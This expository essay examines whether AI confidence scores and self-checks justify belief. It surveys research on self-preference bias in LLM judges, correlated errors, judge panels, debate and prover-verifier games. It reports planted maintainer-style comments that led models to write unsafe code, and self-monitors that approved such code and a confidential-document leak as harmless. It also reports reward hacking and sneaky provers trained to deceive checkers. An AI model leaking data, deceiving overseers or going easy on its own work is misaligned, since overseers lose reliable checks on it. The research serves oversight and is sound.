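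Thomson's explanation is that bare statistics lack the right causal connection to what happened. MIT OpenCourseWare course notes on her paper describe the underlying concern as being that a correct verdict shouldn't be just luck. Enoch and Fisher appeal to sensitivity. Evidence for a claim is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. If the man in the stadium had paid, the organisers' figures would be practically the same, but if the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so.

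Sensitivity is a useful test for confidence scores because it can show whether the buyer's 92% resembles the ticket count. If the assistant gave every answer 92%, the score would be no better than the organisers' figures. If it calculated the score from this contract, a different contract might have lowered the score or changed the answer. The manufacturer can check by editing copies of the agreement, rewriting clause 14 to freeze prices in one and adding a strict cap elsewhere in another. Suppose the assistant changes its answer for the first copy but repeats the old answer, still at 92%, for the second. Its answer then depends on the wording of clause 14, as a witness's report depends on what the witness saw. But it doesn't depend on whether a cap exists elsewhere, so on that question the 92% is like the ticket count.

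Enoch and his co-authors think courts should reject statistics because of incentives, not because of sensitivity itself, since a court's job isn't to promote good epistemology. If the attendance figures were enough to make a spectator liable, buying a ticket would not protect him, so he would have less reason to buy one. A manufacturer could create the same problem by rejecting every price increase because most of its suppliers had no right to one. A supplier would then gain little by negotiating a clause that gave it that right.

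The suspicion of statistics doesn't extend to every decision. Enoch and Spectre point out that a physician who has only statistical evidence should use it to reach a diagnosis, and would be negligent not to. But a probability that is good enough for a diagnosis can be useless as a ground for resentment. If nearly everyone in an office speaks ill of colleagues behind their backs, it would be ridiculous to resent one particular colleague for it on that basis alone, although he very probably did it.

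### Who has to assess the reliability

Under a purely reliabilist view, the buyer's belief is justified if the assistant is reliable, whether or not anyone knows it. That standard doesn't help her decide whether to rely on the assistant. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) accept much of computational reliabilism but argue that responsible people also need reasons to think the system is reliable.

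They also argue that reliability belongs to the person and the system together. Their example is a robot that helps police search for hazards such as a dirty bomb. Its screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may think the object is certainly a door, but someone who knows the system's limitations will be more careful. So one person may form beliefs reliably from the same screen that misleads another. The robot also maps radiation, which currently works for solid sources. In a laboratory contaminated by a spilled liquid, an officer who didn't know this could take a map showing no radiation as a sign of safety.

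Schmidt and Blatt hold that the degree of reliability required depends on the moral stakes. They use a well-known example about a bank. Someone wants to make a deposit on a Friday, but she sees long queues and goes home because she correctly remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays. Most people would say she knew the bank would be open if missing the deposit would mean a small fine, but many would say she didn't know and should have checked if missing it would be disastrous. Some philosophers hold instead that she knew equally well in both cases but had more reason to check in the second. On either view, the buyer needs stronger grounds when more money is at risk.

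A single success rate can also hide the errors that matter most. The philosopher Paul Humphreys points out that some errors are too rare to affect a system's statistics but serious enough to affect its reliability. Eight wrong readings in a hundred might all concern postage, or one might commit the firm to years of overpayment.

Most users can't assess all this themselves. Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it, and to test how well trained users do with the system as well as how the system does alone. The certifiers would need a "construction model", which lists the system's main parts and design choices, the problems its developers foresee and what they have done about them. This concedes something to the advocates of transparency, because somebody has to know roughly how the system works to know where it is likely to fail. Whether a buyer can rely on the system's record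 therefore depends on who compiled it. If the vendor chose the test contracts and nobody else has seen them, the buyer has only the vendor's word that the system is right 92% of the time when it reports 92% confidence.

### Scores as part of a justification

Between these positions, an owner can treat a score as one input to a justification without letting it justify a categorical answer on its own. Jülich takes this view of probabilistic methods in general. He argues that they can contribute to the certificate a system needs before it may assert anything, but that they are not sufficient. Many of their guarantees hold only relative to a reference class, and they usually don't settle when a categorical statement is warranted under standards that the public can know and challenge.

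In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court took a similar position on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The court allowed judges to consider the score, with limitations and cautions. Konrad and colleagues cite criticism of the tool's secrecy and later research in which it predicted reoffending no better than a simple model with two features. They rate criminal justice low on both independent checking and people's ability to contest these scores. Calling a score one factor among several does little to help a defendant who can't examine it, especially if the judge gives it most of the weight.

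The middle position is easier to follow for the contract assistant. The firm can use the score to decide which readings a lawyer sees first, and keep it on file with the date and contents of the test that supports it. The lawyer then relies on the contract when stating that the supplier may raise its prices. A good score does justify the claim that answers with this score have been right about 92% of the time on contracts of a certain kind. The test results are evidence for that claim, and anyone with access to them can dispute it. The claim that clause 14 permits a price increase needs different evidence.

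### What the buyer may believe, do and defend

If the test was sound and this contract resembles the ones in it, the buyer has good reason to be about 92% confident that clause 14 permits the increase. Believing it outright goes further. If she believed outright each of a hundred answers with that score, she would believe that all hundred were right while expecting about eight to be wrong. Similarly, a lottery ticket holder may be almost certain to lose, but people hesitate to say that she knows she will. The buyer can avoid the problem by staying 92% confident and treating the question as open. To settle the question, she needs to read clause 14 and the definition in clause 2, and search for caps. Her confidence will then no longer depend on the score.

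She may be able to act without closing the question. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer and *C* is the cost of a check that would catch the error, checking is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\,L > C$$

A calibrated score of 92% leaves an 8% chance of error, so if fifteen minutes of a lawyer's time costs €60, a check is worth making when an error would cost more than €60 ÷ 0.08, or €750. The buyer can reasonably pay a disputed €200 on the score alone, but should call the lawyer before accepting an increase that could cost the firm €100,000. If answers marked 92% are right only 75% of the time, the threshold falls to €240, and relying on the score would lead her to skip checks worth making. A calibrated score is more useful for this decision than most explanations, because explanations seldom include a probability.

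She needs more than this when she has to justify the decision to someone else. If she pays the increase and the finance director asks why, "The assistant was 92% confident" explains why she paid, and may excuse her, but it doesn't show that the firm owed the money. The need is clearer if the assistant gives the opposite answer and the firm refuses to pay. The supplier will ask which clause forbids the increase. It can dispute the firm's reading of clause 22, but the assistant's success rate on other companies' contracts gives it nothing to dispute. If the firm also accuses the supplier of deliberately overcharging, it resembles the office worker who resents a colleague because of a statistic.

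The firm doesn't need to have the answer ready before every small payment, because the contract is on file and a lawyer can read it when somebody objects. But a parole board that has only a risk score may have no document to consult when the prisoner asks for its reasons.

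## How AI systems misjudge their own work

The contract assistant reported 92% confidence, and it also checked its own reading of clause 14 and marked it correct. The usefulness of that check depends on whether a model judges its own work as strictly as it would if someone else had done it.

### The same action, seen as the model's own

A conversation with a language model alternates between the user's turns and the model's. A developer who wants a model to check an action it took can paste the action into the user's turn of a new conversation. Asking a follow-up question in the same conversation, such as "How risky was that?", is simpler and cheaper.

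Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *Self-Attribution Bias* by having ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate actions in a fresh conversation, in the same turn as the action, or in a later turn of the same conversation.

In one test, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated them for correctness, and a test suite showed which patches worked. The ratings were scored by AUROC, the chance that a working patch is rated above a failing one, counting ties as half. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same turn as the patch. A failing patch therefore outranked a working one in about 1 pair in 100 in the fresh conversation and 11 in 100 in the same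 turn. Ratings rose for both kinds of patch, but more for the failing ones.

In a security test, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code, disguised as notes from its maintainers, with instructions to write unsafe code. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed, then asked the model whether to approve them. In one setting, approval was five times as likely when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of its own leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when asked in a follow-up. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

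Telling the model who wrote a patch had little effect. In fresh conversations, average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before it answered didn't consistently reduce the bias.

Every model showed the bias, but not in every task. When rating how harmful essays were, seven of the ten were harsher on average if the conversation falsely presented the essay as theirs.

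### Why tests on fixed examples miss the bias

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples, which lets everyone compare results on the same material. They can place another model's patch in the conversation as if the monitor had written it, then ask the monitor to rate it. When Khullar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate GPT-5's patches this way, the AUROC was 0.99 both in the same turn and in a later one. This result would lead a developer to conclude that a follow-up question works as well as a fresh conversation, even though the model in the finished product would be rating patches it had written itself.

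That comparison changes both the judge and the arrangement, so it can't prove the point alone. But Khullar and colleagues also had many pairs of models rate each other's code, and the ratings were inflated mostly when a model rated its own. They infer that a model somehow recognises its own output, and that placing work it didn't write in the model's turn isn't enough to produce the full effect.

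The error can also make a developer's approval threshold too low. Suppose failing patches in the fixed set score at most 6 out of 10, so the developer approves everything that scores 7 or more. If the model scores its own failing patches two points higher, some of them will pass.

These tasks were short, with one action each, and the size of the bias in long working sessions is unknown. A fresh conversation would avoid this bias, but it wouldn't correct a misreading that the model repeats. Khullar and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Tsui and colleagues, in which models corrected errors in text from outside sources but failed to correct identical errors in their own output. The assistant's second look at clause 14 was the less reliable kind of check, because its first answer was already in the conversation.

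### Telling bias from a better answer

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above others of equal quality. It is difficult to measure because the outputs being compared may differ in quality. If a strong model picks its own answers over a weak model's 80% of the time, it may be biased, or its answers may be better 80% of the time. Khullar and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the action the same.

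Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, corrected for quality by asking three other models to judge the same pairs of answers. They treated the combined verdict as a gold label, meaning a stand-in for the truth, and subtracted:

$$\text{bias} = w_{\text{judge}} - w_{\text{gold}}$$

Here *w*<sub>judge</sub> is how often the judge picks its own answer, and *w*<sub>gold</sub> is how often the gold labels do. In one comparison, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over those of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time. The gold labels favoured Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by that standard Qwen underrated its own answers by 2.2 percentage points. Llama picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, so comparing the two judges without the gold labels would have suggested that Qwen was slightly biased towards itself.

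The gold labels are themselves model judgments. In a sample of 100 pairs, they agreed with human annotators on 74, although the overall win rates were close, at 66% and 63%. The labels are therefore more useful for measuring an average than for deciding an individual case.

Chen and colleagues also measured much more bias in small models. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, had a bias of 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. But a judge that can't tell good answers from bad can get a high figure without preferring its own. If it chooses at random, it picks its own answer half the time, so if its answers deserve to win only 8% of the time, the formula gives a bias of 42 points.

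Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, removed this effect with matched comparisons:

1. Find a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer.
2. Record the probability that the judge nevertheless votes for its own answer.
3. Find a third model whose answer is also worse than the reference.
4. Record the probability that the judge votes for that answer over the reference.
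5. Subtract the second probability from the first.

If the judge is merely confused by the question, it should favour both inferior answers about equally. If it favours its own more often, the difference is self-preference. The table gives some of the results.

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | General instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
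| Qwen2.5-32B | General instructions | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The smallest Qwen model chose almost at random, which probably explains much of the bias that Chen and colleagues found in it. Across 37,448 comparisons, uncertainty about the question explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half the results were no longer statistically significant after accounting for it. The remaining self-preference was concentrated in particular models and tasks, and larger models tended to show more of it. Asking judges to reason step by step reduced it in some cases and increased it in others.

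The correction matters to researchers studying why a judge errs, but it is less reassuring to an owner. Before the correction, Llama-3.3-70B gave 65.4% of the vote on MMLU to its own answers when they were worse. Even if confusion explained that entire figure, the model's approval of its own work would be a poor check.

### Bias with objective criteria

Vague standards might seem to leave more room for favouritism than a checklist does. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program could verify, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether a piece of code passes a given test. The judges had to decide by reading. For each judge, the researchers calculated

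$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that it marks as passes}}{\text{average share for unrelated models' failures}}$$

If a judge wrongly passes 10% of its own failures and 5% of other models' failures, its ratio is 2. The ratio is 1 if it wrongly passes both at the same rate, however lenient it is.

On the coding tests, the ratio was 20.15 for GPT-5 and 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 0.83 for the largest Qwen model. GPT-5 made few mistakes, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it was far more likely to make them in its own favour. On the instructions about matters such as commas, most ratios were only slightly above 1, and only two were clearly above it.

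A strong programmer's remaining bugs may be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the problems by how often all twelve judges assessed them correctly. Within the three hardest groups, GPT-5's ratio still ranged from about 7 to 15, so difficulty apparently explains only part of the gap. Grouping by difficulty is a rougher control than Roytburg's matched answers. A model that misunderstands a problem can write a faulty program and then approve it for the same reason, even when other judges have no trouble with the problem.

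They also examined HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that uses criteria written by people, including some about matters of judgement such as tone. After adjusting for its general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself more than four points out of 100 higher than a panel of five models did. Google's smallest Gemma model scored itself nearly eleven points higher. The Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves. A four-point difference could change the order of leading models in a ranking, though the panel's score is only an estimate of the right one.

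*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another study of medical answers, compared how each judge ranked its own answer with how outside judges ranked it. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, and removing the written criteria didn't weaken the effect.

### Possible causes

One proposed cause of models' preference for their own text is self-recognition. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that models better at identifying their own text also preferred it more strongly. Another proposed cause is familiarity. Wataoka and colleagues argued the same year that judges favour text they find predictable, and a model's own text is usually predictable to it. A label naming the author could also influence the judge, whatever the text is like.

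These causes are hard to separate in ordinary prose because a model's style, quality and familiarity appear together. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style by having models select ready-made sentences instead of writing their own. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, and did so 30 times. A simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance, so each model had recognisable preferences. The same ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

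Without labels, seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average. One of them, Kimi K2.6, gave itself 1.09 points more than it gave others, but nearly every other judge also scored Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues then excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores, and controlled for selection quality and judge strictness. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, which is practically zero.

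They then paired selections that a judge had scored about equally and labelled each one as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The label "your own selection" raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the other label, while the true source made almost no difference. Six of the ten judges both raised scores for work labelled as theirs and lowered them for work labelled as another's. In a second experiment, labelling a research proposal as the judge's own raised its score for novelty but lowered its score for feasibility.

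The experiment shows that a label can cause bias even when style plays no part. It is weaker evidence against familiarity as a cause. Chae and colleagues argue that a model's own selection should have been the most familiar to it, yet the model showed no preference for it. But Wataoka's theory concerns how predictable the wording is, and all the sentences came from the same list. For ordinary text, wording still seems to matter. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in a common style, the measured bias of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Pombal and colleagues found that the bias correlated more with self-recognition and output length than with predictability.

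The result also seems to conflict with the finding that naming the author has little effect on ratings of code, but the effects are closer in size than their descriptions suggest. Relative to the scale, a shift of 0.43 out of seven is about as large as the half a point out of ten that Khullar and colleagues considered small compared with the effect of the conversation. The subject probably matters too, since judging a story idea leaves more room for interpretation than judging whether code has a security hole. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, by about 8%. Hiding the names is therefore unlikely to be enough to remove the bias, at least where the text contains clues to who wrote it.

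### Job applicants and the employer's model

Self-preference can affect people when applicants use a language model to write a CV and employers use one to read it. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 CVs that people had written before such tools were common. They had models rewrite only the opening summary, using the facts in the rest of the CV. A model then chose between the original summary and its own version.

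After statistical controls for length, tone and other features of the writing, the larger models showed a bias of 67% to 82% toward their own summaries. This figure is the probability that a model chooses its own summary minus the probability that it chooses the human one, so a model with a bias of 82% would choose its own about 91% of the time. The three models compared with human annotators also chose their own summaries in cases where the annotators preferred the original.

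They next simulated shortlisting for 24 occupations. Each pool contained two versions of five candidates, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary by the judging model. These ten versions competed for four interviews, so a neutral judge would pick two of each kind on average. Depending on the occupation, versions with the model's own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting.

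Much of this may be a preference for AI writing in general. When the rival summary came from another model, DeepSeek-V3 still favoured its own by 12% to 15.5% after the controls, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's summaries over its own. With human annotators as the standard, none of the preferences between models was statistically significant. The simulation never put the judge's own summaries in the same pool as another model's, so it can't show how much an applicant gains by choosing the employer's model over a different one.

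An applicant who wrote her own summary loses the interview either way. She would also have trouble finding out why, because an employer checking for race or sex discrimination wouldn't normally compare applicants by the software they used.

### When the verdict steers the next answer

In a refinement loop, a model drafts an answer, scores it, revises it and repeats, keeping the version with the highest score. Any error in the scoring therefore affects which version it keeps. Suppose the contract assistant writes three summaries of the supply agreement that all deserve 6 out of 10, but scores them 5.5, 6.2 and 7.1. It keeps the last one and reports 7.1. The score has risen by 1.6 points since the first draft, although the summary is no better.

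That happens even if the errors are random. A judge that favours its own style will also push each revision further toward that style. According to Xu and colleagues, a 2024 study led by Wenda Xu (a different Xu) found that such loops made the text more fluent and coherent but also strengthened the models' preference for their own outputs. If a loop tells the model that it is revising its own draft, that label may add its own effect.

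Verdicts used in training can change how a model behaves. Qwen-AgentWorld, for example, learned to insert assurances of success. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn the reward without doing the task better. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed it up, but they haven't tested this.

### Training on a model's own majority vote

Some methods do without a judge and treat a model's most common answer as the right one. A 2025 paper by Zuo and colleagues introduced this as test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on questions that have no answer key. *TTVS* (2026) sets out the procedure. The model answers a question *N* times, and a program extracts the final answers *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>*N*</sub>. The most frequent one becomes the label *y*\*, and each attempt earns the reward

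$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = y^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If six of ten attempts give 12 and four give 15, training makes 12 more likely, whether or not 12 is correct.

A model can learn something from its own majority vote because the majority answer is often more accurate than a single attempt. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that one method of this kind matched training on correct labels when tested on harder questions and other subjects.

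*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways a majority vote among a model's own answers can produce a wrong label. A small sample may miss the model's usual answer by chance, or the usual answer may itself be wrong. More attempts help only with the first problem. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time. A vote of five attempts picks the wrong answer about 32% of the time, and a vote of 51 about 7% of the time. If the model is right 40% of the time, going from five attempts to 51 raises the chance of a wrong label from 68% to about 93%.

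The paper also mentions recent reports of failure and collapse in this kind of training. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is named after one such failure, in which a wrong consensus reinforces itself until the correct answer no longer appears among the attempts and later votes cannot reward it.

A simplified calculation shows how the average can improve while this happens. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on 70 questions and 40% of the time on another 30, always with a single wrong alternative. Its accuracy is

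$$0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.54$$

If training makes a model give its majority answer every time, its overall accuracy rises to 70%, but its accuracy on the 30 harder questions falls from 40% to zero. Someone who looked only at the average would call the training a success.

Other methods use no vote and reward the model directly for being certain. They carry a similar risk, because a model can earn that reward by becoming more certain of a wrong answer.

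Both kinds of training can also remove a useful warning sign, which is disagreement among a model's answers to the same question. Before training, the model in the example gave conflicting answers to every question, so its answers looked doubtful. Afterwards, it answers each of the 100 questions the same way every time, including the 30 it now always gets wrong. If the contract assistant had applied the special definition of "charges" in four readings out of ten, the buyer could have seen the disagreement and called a lawyer. After such training, the assistant could overlook the definition every time and report 100% agreement.

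## Giving the judgement to a separate judge

If the assistant is a poor judge of its own reading of clause 14, the manufacturer can have a separate judge check it, which could be anything from the same model in a new conversation to a lawyer. A judge that has less in common with the assistant should share fewer of its mistakes, but usually costs more.

### The same model, without the signs of authorship

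The smallest change is to start a fresh conversation, which takes only one more run of the model. A program copies in the contract, the question and the answer, and adds a prompt to judge whether the answer is right. In Khullar and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 distinguished its own failing patches from working ones much more reliably this way. But the model can still repeat a misreading, such as overlooking the special definition of "charges" in clause 2.

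The program should also leave out any label that names the author, because Chae and colleagues found that the label alone raised scores. Removing it takes no extra runs, but the author's style remains. Rewriting both answers in a common style can more than halve the measured bias, as it did for one small Llama model. However, this takes an extra run for each answer, and the rewriter may change the meaning. If it changed "may" to "will", the judge would assess a claim the assistant never made.

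The judge can also compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, before choosing between them. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested this on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as practically equal. It required only a change to the prompt and reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. Switching to a stronger model isn't a reliable remedy, since the more capable of the 20 models they tested often showed more self-preference.

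### Steering the judge from inside

Someone with access to a model's activations can try to remove the bias directly. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to the activations while the model runs. One way to get such a vector is to take the average difference between the activations when the judge is biased and when it isn't. Another is to search for a vector that makes the unbiased verdict more likely.

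The judge was Llama-3.1-8B, which compared its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's. Three other models decided by majority vote which summary was better. The table shows how often each method changed the judge's vote when the prompt didn't reveal which model had written each summary. It also includes further training of the judge for comparison.

| Method | Wrong votes for its own summary changed | Right votes for its own summary changed | Right votes for the other summary changed |
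|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by average difference | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering by search | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Further training | 49% | 11% | 8% |

A judge that always votes against itself would score 100%, 100% and 0%, so the 97% is less impressive than it looks. Steering by average difference came fairly close to those scores, so it mostly replaced one bias with the opposite one. Further training corrected only half the wrong votes but did much less damage. These results come from one small model and one task. The manufacturer couldn't use steering anyway, because it has no access to the internals of another company's model.

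### When a second model repeats the first one's mistakes

A model from another developer has a different style and different training, so it is less likely to favour the assistant's answer. How much it adds as a judge depends on whether its mistakes are different from the assistant's.

Suppose two judges each miss 10% of the faults in a set of contract readings. If their errors are independent, the share that both miss is

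$$0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.01$$

or 1%. But if the second judge misses 60% of the faults that the first one misses, the share is

$$0.10 \times 0.60 = 0.06$$

or 6%. The second judge then catches only four in ten of the faults that got past the first, instead of nine in ten. Each judge's own accuracy is the same in both cases, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

One way to measure the overlap is to compare how often two judges are right or wrong together with how often they would be by chance:

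$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Independent judges who each miss 10% of faults would both catch 81% and both miss 1%, so *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 0.82. The overlapping judges both catch 86% and both miss 6%, so *c*<sub>obs</sub> is 0.92 and *κ* is about 0.56. A *κ* of 0 would mean that the judges' errors are independent, and 1 would mean that they always miss the same faults.

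Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. This agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

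A judge that shares a model's wrong answer marks it as right. Kim and colleagues used models' own answers to grade other models and found that each judge overestimated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider. It underestimated stronger models because it couldn't give them credit for correctly answering questions it had got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended the formula for *κ* to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to take the models' probabilities into account. They also had nine judges mark free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% against 41%. All nine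 judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. Excluding a judge's own answers from a ranking is therefore not enough to make the ranking fair.

Later measurements mostly agree. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Choosing a judge from another developer helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels for online shops, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

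### Panels

An owner could go further and let several models vote. If every judge is right more often than not and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. Correlated errors weaken this effect, and a formula from survey statistics estimates by how much. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *φ̄*, they are worth about

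$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\varphi}}$$

independent judges. The two overlapping judges in the earlier example have a correlation of 0.56, so together they count as about 1.3.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. In two further tests the best member beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But an owner needs settled cases to find out which member is best.

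Other panels were equivalent to a few more independent judges. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* were equivalent to about 2.6, though the panel did outperform every member. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51. Differences in model family, prompt style and training didn't fully account for the errors the judges shared, so an owner who chooses varied judges can't be sure they're independent.

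Disagreement in a panel is still a useful warning. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and right on 290 of those (90.9%). Of the panel's 280 errors, 251 were in split decisions. Someone who reviewed every split decision could have caught those 251, about 90% of the errors, but would have had to read 681 pairs, and the 29 unanimous errors would have gone unflagged.

Combining models' votes can't help when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 (5.2%) of the 330 problems that every model attempted, so no method of choosing among their answers could get more than 94.8% right. The correlations between pairs of models predicted joint failure on only about 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is rough because it rests on 17 problems, some of which may have faulty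 answer keys. But Chen also proved that pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails together, so an owner has to measure joint failure directly, on cases with known answers.

A panel also multiplies the cost, since nine judges have to read the forty-page contract nine times.

### Debate

In a panel, no judge has a reason to look for what the others missed. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, gives a second model that reason. In a typical version:

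1. Two models, often copies of one model, defend different answers to a question.
2. Both can see all the material, such as the whole contract. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, sees the question and whatever the debaters present.
3. The debaters take turns to make arguments, quote evidence and attack each other's claims.
4. The judge picks a winner. The winner earns a reward and the loser an equal penalty, so each debater gains by exposing the other's errors.

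Debate relies on the hope that finding a flaw is easier than hiding one. Suppose one debater claims that the supplier may raise its prices by 9%. To win dishonestly, it must hide or explain away the cap in clause 22, while its opponent only has to quote the clause. The judge can then decide by reading a few lines instead of forty pages. Irving and colleagues proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge of limited ability could settle much harder questions through debate than by checking one adviser's argument.

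Debate therefore addresses one-sided persuasion and omissions, but it can't expose what neither debater knows. If both are copies of a model that misreads "charges", neither will raise the definition in clause 2. Debate also takes several model runs per question, plus the judge's time.

The main experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read in full. The judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on similar questions. Human judges were right 88% of the time, up from 60% without help, and model judges 76%, up from 48%. Some of that gain must come just from getting any information about the story. Zachary Kenton and colleagues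 found the same year that debate beat consultancy on every kind of task they tried. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text the judge lacked, but results were mixed on other tasks.

Contract review resembles the favourable case because the debaters can quote a document that the judge has no time to read. A program can check the quotations, so neither debater can invent a clause.

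### Prover-verifier games

A prover-verifier game trains a model to write answers that a weaker judge can check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried one in 2024 on school arithmetic problems with known answers:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a written solution is correct. It sees the problem and the solution.
2. A larger model, the prover, plays one of two roles, which the verifier doesn't know. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for solutions that are wrong but convince the verifier.
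3. The verifier trains again on solutions from both roles, including the ones that fooled it, and the cycle repeats.

The sneaky role keeps the verifier from relying on superficial signs such as a confident tone. As training went on, people with limited time became better at checking the helpful solutions, even though no people took part in the game. These people also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, so the method also produces a model that is good at deceiving people.

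Training the helpful prover to give checkable answers made it less accurate than a model trained only to reach correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. When a model was trained for correct answers alone, however, people checking its most heavily optimised solutions made nearly twice as many errors. The more accurate model is better if nobody checks the answers, but a law firm whose lawyers must defend each reading of a contract may prefer a slightly less accurate assistant whose mistakes they can find.

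The game needs an answer key during training to determine which solutions deserve the helpful reward, but contract law has far fewer settled answers than school arithmetic.

### Long arguments with a hidden flaw

Flaws are hard to find in some arguments. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described debates in which a dishonest debater uses an obfuscated argument, which breaks a false claim into a long series of plausible steps. At least one step must be wrong, but neither debater can tell which. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is suspect, but the judge can't distinguish the argument from a long, valid one.

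In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras replied with different rules, called prover-estimator debate. A prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one and argues that its estimate is too high or too low. The two repeat this process on that claim until they reach one the judge can check. The estimator does well if its probabilities withstand the prover's challenges, so it no longer has to find the flaw.

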